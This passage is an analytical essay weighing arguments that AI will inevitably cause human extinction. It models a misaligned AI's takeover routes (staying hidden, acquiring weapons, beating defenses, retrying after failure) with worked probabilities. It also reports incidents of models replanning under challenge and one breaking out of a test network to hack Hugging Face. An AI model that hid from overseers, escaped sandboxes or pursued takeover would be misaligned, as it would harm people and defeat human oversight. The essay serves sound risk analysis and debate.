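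All of these numbers are rough. Hinton told *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to make such an estimate, though he thought 1 percent would be silly. In 2024 he had said more than 50 percent. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research and called predictions of doom hurtful. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that the danger was serious. Nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

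Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. That is true, and it counts most heavily against people who are nearly certain that AI will cause extinction. An estimate of 10 percent leaves a lot of room for error, but an estimate of 99.5 percent gives survival only a 1-in-200 chance, and someone would have to know a great deal about superintelligence to justify it.

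*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano based his estimate partly on the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. If those results raised his estimate, a year of disappointing results should lower it.

### What a proponent gives up with the machines

Pointing to existing means of mass harm doesn't make extinction any less likely, because a superintelligence that could build molecular machines could also release a plague. But a proponent who has stopped defending molecular machines because they are speculative has to justify a 95 percent chance of extinction with plagues, manipulation, sabotage and economic power alone.

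Existing means of mass harm make it much harder to show that catastrophe is inevitable, because they have weak points that Yudkowsky's machines lacked. Those machines would work completely if they worked at all. By contrast, RAND found that the world has too few nuclear warheads to kill everyone, health authorities have practice at isolating the sick, and some water plants have valves that only turn by hand. An AI would usually have to succeed at several steps in a row, and people could interrupt it at any of them.

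The history of these weapons is also a history of survivors. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, and then people eradicated it. (There is a catch in arguing from history like this, since if a plague had ever killed everyone, nobody would be here to mention it. But the catch doesn't apply to single islands or peoples. The diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed most of the population in many places, and usually left some people alive.)

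Proponents can fairly answer that no past plague had a superintelligence behind it. But then their confidence rests on what a superintelligence could do, and the track record of plagues no longer supports it.

Existing means do support the weaker claims. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* makes the same point as Karnofsky, that millions of AIs no smarter than people might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If ordinary weapons are sufficient, AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability, and therefore sooner. So relying on existing means instead of the machines strengthens the case that AI could cause a catastrophe but weakens the case that it must.

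### A worked chain

Some made-up numbers show how far existing means can take the argument. Assume that a capable misaligned AI already exists and wants people gone.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|
| The AI prepares without anyone stopping it | 0.8 |
| It gets hold of the means | 0.7 |
| The attack gets past the defenses | 0.5 |
| The harm becomes extinction, and not a disaster that some people survive | 0.6 |

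The chance that all four steps succeed is:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17

Each step has at least an even chance of success, but the whole route still fails five times out of six. The probability given to the last step is generous, since nobody has shown that sabotage or even a plague would kill all the survivors.

Now give the AI four routes of this strength, and assume that they are independent:

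1 − (1 − 0.168)⁴ ≈ 0.52

That would be a terrible risk, and it would barely justify saying "probably", but it is far below 95 percent. To reach 95 percent with four independent routes, each route would need about a 0.53 chance of success (1 − 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.95), so the average step would have to succeed about 85 percent of the time. Seventeen independent routes as good as the original one would also be enough.

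The routes probably aren't independent either. If people catch the AI preparing a plague, they will probably look for its other projects and shut those down too. If it can't keep its computers running without people, that is a problem whichever weapon it uses. Suppose that the first and last steps are the same for all four routes, so that they succeed or fail together:

0.8 × 0.6 × (1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.5)⁴) ≈ 0.39

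In this version, even if the AI had a thousand routes, its chance of success would never rise above 0.48, the chance that both shared steps succeed. A long list of weapons adds very little to the chance of success if they all fail for the same reason.

This calculation leaves out attacks that reinforce each other. RAND's team thought that nuclear strikes might kill the survivors of a very deadly disease, which a separate chain of probabilities for each weapon would miss. The result also depends on what counts as success. If the AI only has to take permanent control, the last step might be 0.9 instead of 0.6, and the chance that at least one of four independent routes succeeds would be about 69 percent. Christiano's even odds were for takeover, so they are easier to defend by pointing to existing means than even odds of extinction would be.

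### An opponent that tries again

Proponents have a good objection to chains like this. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky has cited this as an example of how anyone can make an event look unlikely by cutting it into enough pieces. People tend to forget that a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than they first thought, so the later stages should get better odds. Similarly, an AI that has hidden from its makers for a year is probably good at other things too.

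An intelligent opponent also doesn't give up when a step fails. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and immediately makes a new plan if its current one is blocked. MIRI argues that any AI able to finish long and complicated tasks will need the same persistence, because it will keep running into obstacles.

If the AI gets one more independent try at any step it fails, the chances of success at the four steps rise to 0.96, 0.91, 0.75 and 0.84, and the chance of completing the whole route rises from 17 percent to about 55 percent. With four independent routes like this, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96 percent, without any new technology. Someone defending the inevitability claim with existing means should probably argue this way.

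But it only works if failing is cheap. An AI that loses a chess game can start another, but an AI that people catch building a weapon may not get a second chance to hide. Suppose it can retry everything except staying hidden, and that being caught ends all four routes:

0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.91 × 0.75 × 0.84)⁴) ≈ 0.77

The argument depends a lot on what happens after the first failure. The AISI incident of July 2026 offers a little evidence on both sides. Mythos 5 replanned when someone challenged its code, as MIRI would expect, but AISI's security team noticed within three days.

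Christiano thinks people might notice and still fail to respond. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the Toronto audience an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic action, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI itself or its abuse by the government or technology companies. That seems plausible, given how people argued about Covid-19 even as others were dying of it. But people also produced vaccines within a year. Defenders can change their plans too, so a chain of steps in which only the AI gets extra tries is as lopsided as one in which it gets none.

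### The stronger chess player

Proponents usually have another reply, and many of them would say that everything above misses the point. It goes roughly like this.

The lower-bound argument is that a superintelligence could use plans people have thought of, such as the plague and the blackout, but would do so only if it had nothing better, so its chance of winning is at least as high as the best of those plans would give it. The argument doesn't require anyone to know what the better plan is. A chess fan can't predict Stockfish's next move against a grandmaster, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does, but the fan can still predict who will win. MIRI adds that AI doesn't stay near the human level for long. In Go, it went within a year from never having beaten the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and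 a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry's officers could work out that they would survive every weapon they knew about, and still be killed within hours by weapons they didn't know about.

The lower-bound argument is valid as far as it goes. If the named routes have a 52 percent chance of working, a superintelligence's chance is at least 52 percent. But "at least 52" is not "at least 95", and the difference has to come from plans that nobody has named. Call the chance that one of those succeeds when all the named ones fail *u*. Then:

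1 − (1 − 0.52) × (1 − u) = 0.95, so u ≈ 0.90

A proponent who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 95 percent must therefore be about 90 percent sure that something else would cause it if plagues, manipulation, sabotage and economic control all failed.

The chess comparison is supposed to supply that 90 percent. In chess, though, the confidence comes from a long record of games. Ratings turn that record into a forecast, so that a player rated 800 points above another should score about 99 percent:

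1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) ≈ 0.99

There is no rating for superintelligence against humanity, because the two have never competed. Ratings also assume that both sides start with the same pieces. Even Stockfish can't checkmate anyone with a lone king, and in tic-tac-toe a perfect player can only draw against a careful opponent. Skill decides the result when the position leaves enough room for it, and skeptics and proponents disagree about whether the real world does.

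Proponents are surely right that the world is much richer than tic-tac-toe, since physics and biology contain a great many possibilities that nobody has found. Kraus accepts that a superintelligence might speed up research enormously by getting more out of existing data and using its earliest experiments to build better laboratories, but thinks that inventions such as self-replicating microscopic factories might still be hard. Richards and colleagues add that the more intelligent species doesn't always win. Plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by spreading and changing the atmosphere, and many of the animals that died were presumably smarter than plants. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intelligence settles everything, but it isn't very comforting, because it suggests that a mass extinction doesn't require a plan.

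The cavalry comparison brings back the problem that pointing to existing means was supposed to solve. The regiment loses because the modern army has machine guns and aircraft, which were speculative technology in 1825, not because it is better with sabers. If humanity would lose for the same reason, the argument once more depends on weapons that nobody has built or can examine, and Andreessen could again ask what would falsify it.

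Gyges, writing from the skeptics' side, thinks that two discoveries should have made believers in inevitable doom less sure, and sees no sign that they did. The first concerns hardware. Years ago, many people who feared a sudden explosion in AI abilities imagined what Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement". Modern AI needs too much electricity and hardware to fit in a basement, and perhaps five companies do the leading research, so there are far fewer places to watch. The second is that language models turned out to understand human values fairly well. MIRI answers the point about values by saying that an AI can pass an ethics test without caring about ethics. The hardware point is harder to answer, because if the basement scenario was ever part of the reason for being 95 percent sure of doom, losing it should have lowered that confidence.

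But the unnamed plans can be partly tested. A team of experts could choose a harmless task with obstacles, such as getting a file out of a sealed test network, then write down every method they think might work and lock the list away before an AI tries it. If the AI's successful methods are nearly always on the list, people are fairly good at anticipating a clever opponent. If it keeps succeeding in ways that nobody listed, and does so more often as models improve, proponents have reason to give weight to plans they can't name. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a test in what was supposed to be an isolated environment, so the experts' lists would probably have gaps. Still, getting out of a network is much easier than killing everyone, and a result like this would be better evidence about computer security than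 about biology.

### Other ways to survive

The chain starts with the assumption that a capable misaligned AI exists. The inevitability claim also requires a reason to expect one, and most of its critics challenge it on this point.

Cappelen and colleagues turn the question around and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: building extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard.
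- Cultural plateau: people ban the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have a reason.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of doom is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the next fails given that, and so on. Someone who gives each way of surviving a 50 percent chance gets 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. A pessimist who gives each 10 percent gets 66 percent, and a strong optimist who gives each 90 percent gets one in 10,000. Small disagreements about each layer multiply into enormous ones about the total. (Even ranges are slippery. For a pessimist who gives each layer between 5 and 25 percent, the paper puts the chance of doom between 24 and 81 percent, but 0.75⁴ is about 32 percent.)

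Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent, and they don't think optimists can easily get below that. To get the risk down to 5 percent, someone who is 80 percent sure that one of the plateaus will save humanity still has to be 75 percent sure of alignment or oversight. Their figures cover thousands of years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so they aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's.

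The same arithmetic is at least as much of a problem for people who are nearly certain of doom. For the chance of catastrophe to reach 95 percent, each of the four layers would have to fail about 98.7 percent of the time. The book's claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so the two plateaus don't apply, but alignment and oversight would still each need to fail about 97.5 percent of the time. In support of such pessimism, MIRI's researchers argue that current training produces goals nobody intended, that developers can't see those goals, and that the first serious failure would be the last. Existing means of mass harm, such as plagues and power cuts, have no bearing on these arguments.

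None of the four layers is a case in which a powerful AI tries to kill everyone and fails. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" as powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, and treat repeated failure as incredible good luck. They allow that someone might add other survival stories, and a failed attempt using existing means could be one. Without the step about hiding, which oversight already covers, four independent routes based on the worked chain give a 61 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Adding this as a fifth layer would cut the pessimist's estimate from 66 percent to about 40 percent. A proponent can avoid the cut by insisting that superintelligence would find another way, but that has the drawback already described.

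Kraus reaches a similar position by a different argument, and thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds one. On the third, Kraus finds the Sable story unrealistic because the rest of the world doesn't adapt as AI advances. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, on the day it finishes training, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI when a plague begins. Unusually for this debate, later events allow a partial check. By late 2026, AI systems were producing hundreds of new mathematical results, and companies and governments were routinely, if imperfectly, testing leading models for dangerous behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the companies still kept building more capable models.

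Kraus also suggests that cheap AI models could monitor the powerful ones, and that when a superintelligence appears, there may already be billions of other capable AI agents that would oppose a takeover by any single AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with each other against people. Neither side has much evidence yet. Kraus concludes that 99.5 percent is premature, but that skeptics can't declare victory either, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. People can drop the claim of inevitability and still be alarmed. Hubinger, Hinton and Christiano all want much more caution without claiming to be certain.

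### Did debate change anyone's mind?

If the dispute were mostly about facts that people hadn't heard, a long, careful conversation should bring the two sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried such a conversation with 22 people and published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Half were AI specialists who were worried about AI, and the other half were skeptics, mostly superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent.

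The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them for weeks, and looked for questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change their minds. Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups, roughly twenty percentage points, by about one point.

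That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a better scenario will settle the disagreement. But the study was small, and nobody in it had seen an AI break into another company's computers. The groups also agreed more than one would think from the headline numbers. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included a large fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics seem to have been much more doubtful that AI would do terrible harm soon than that it ever could.

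Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with people who have used the models of 2026. In 2025 the Institute did check the short-range predictions from its 2022 tournament that had come due. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had expected an AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. But the people who had predicted the near future most accurately were neither more nor less worried about extinction than everyone else.
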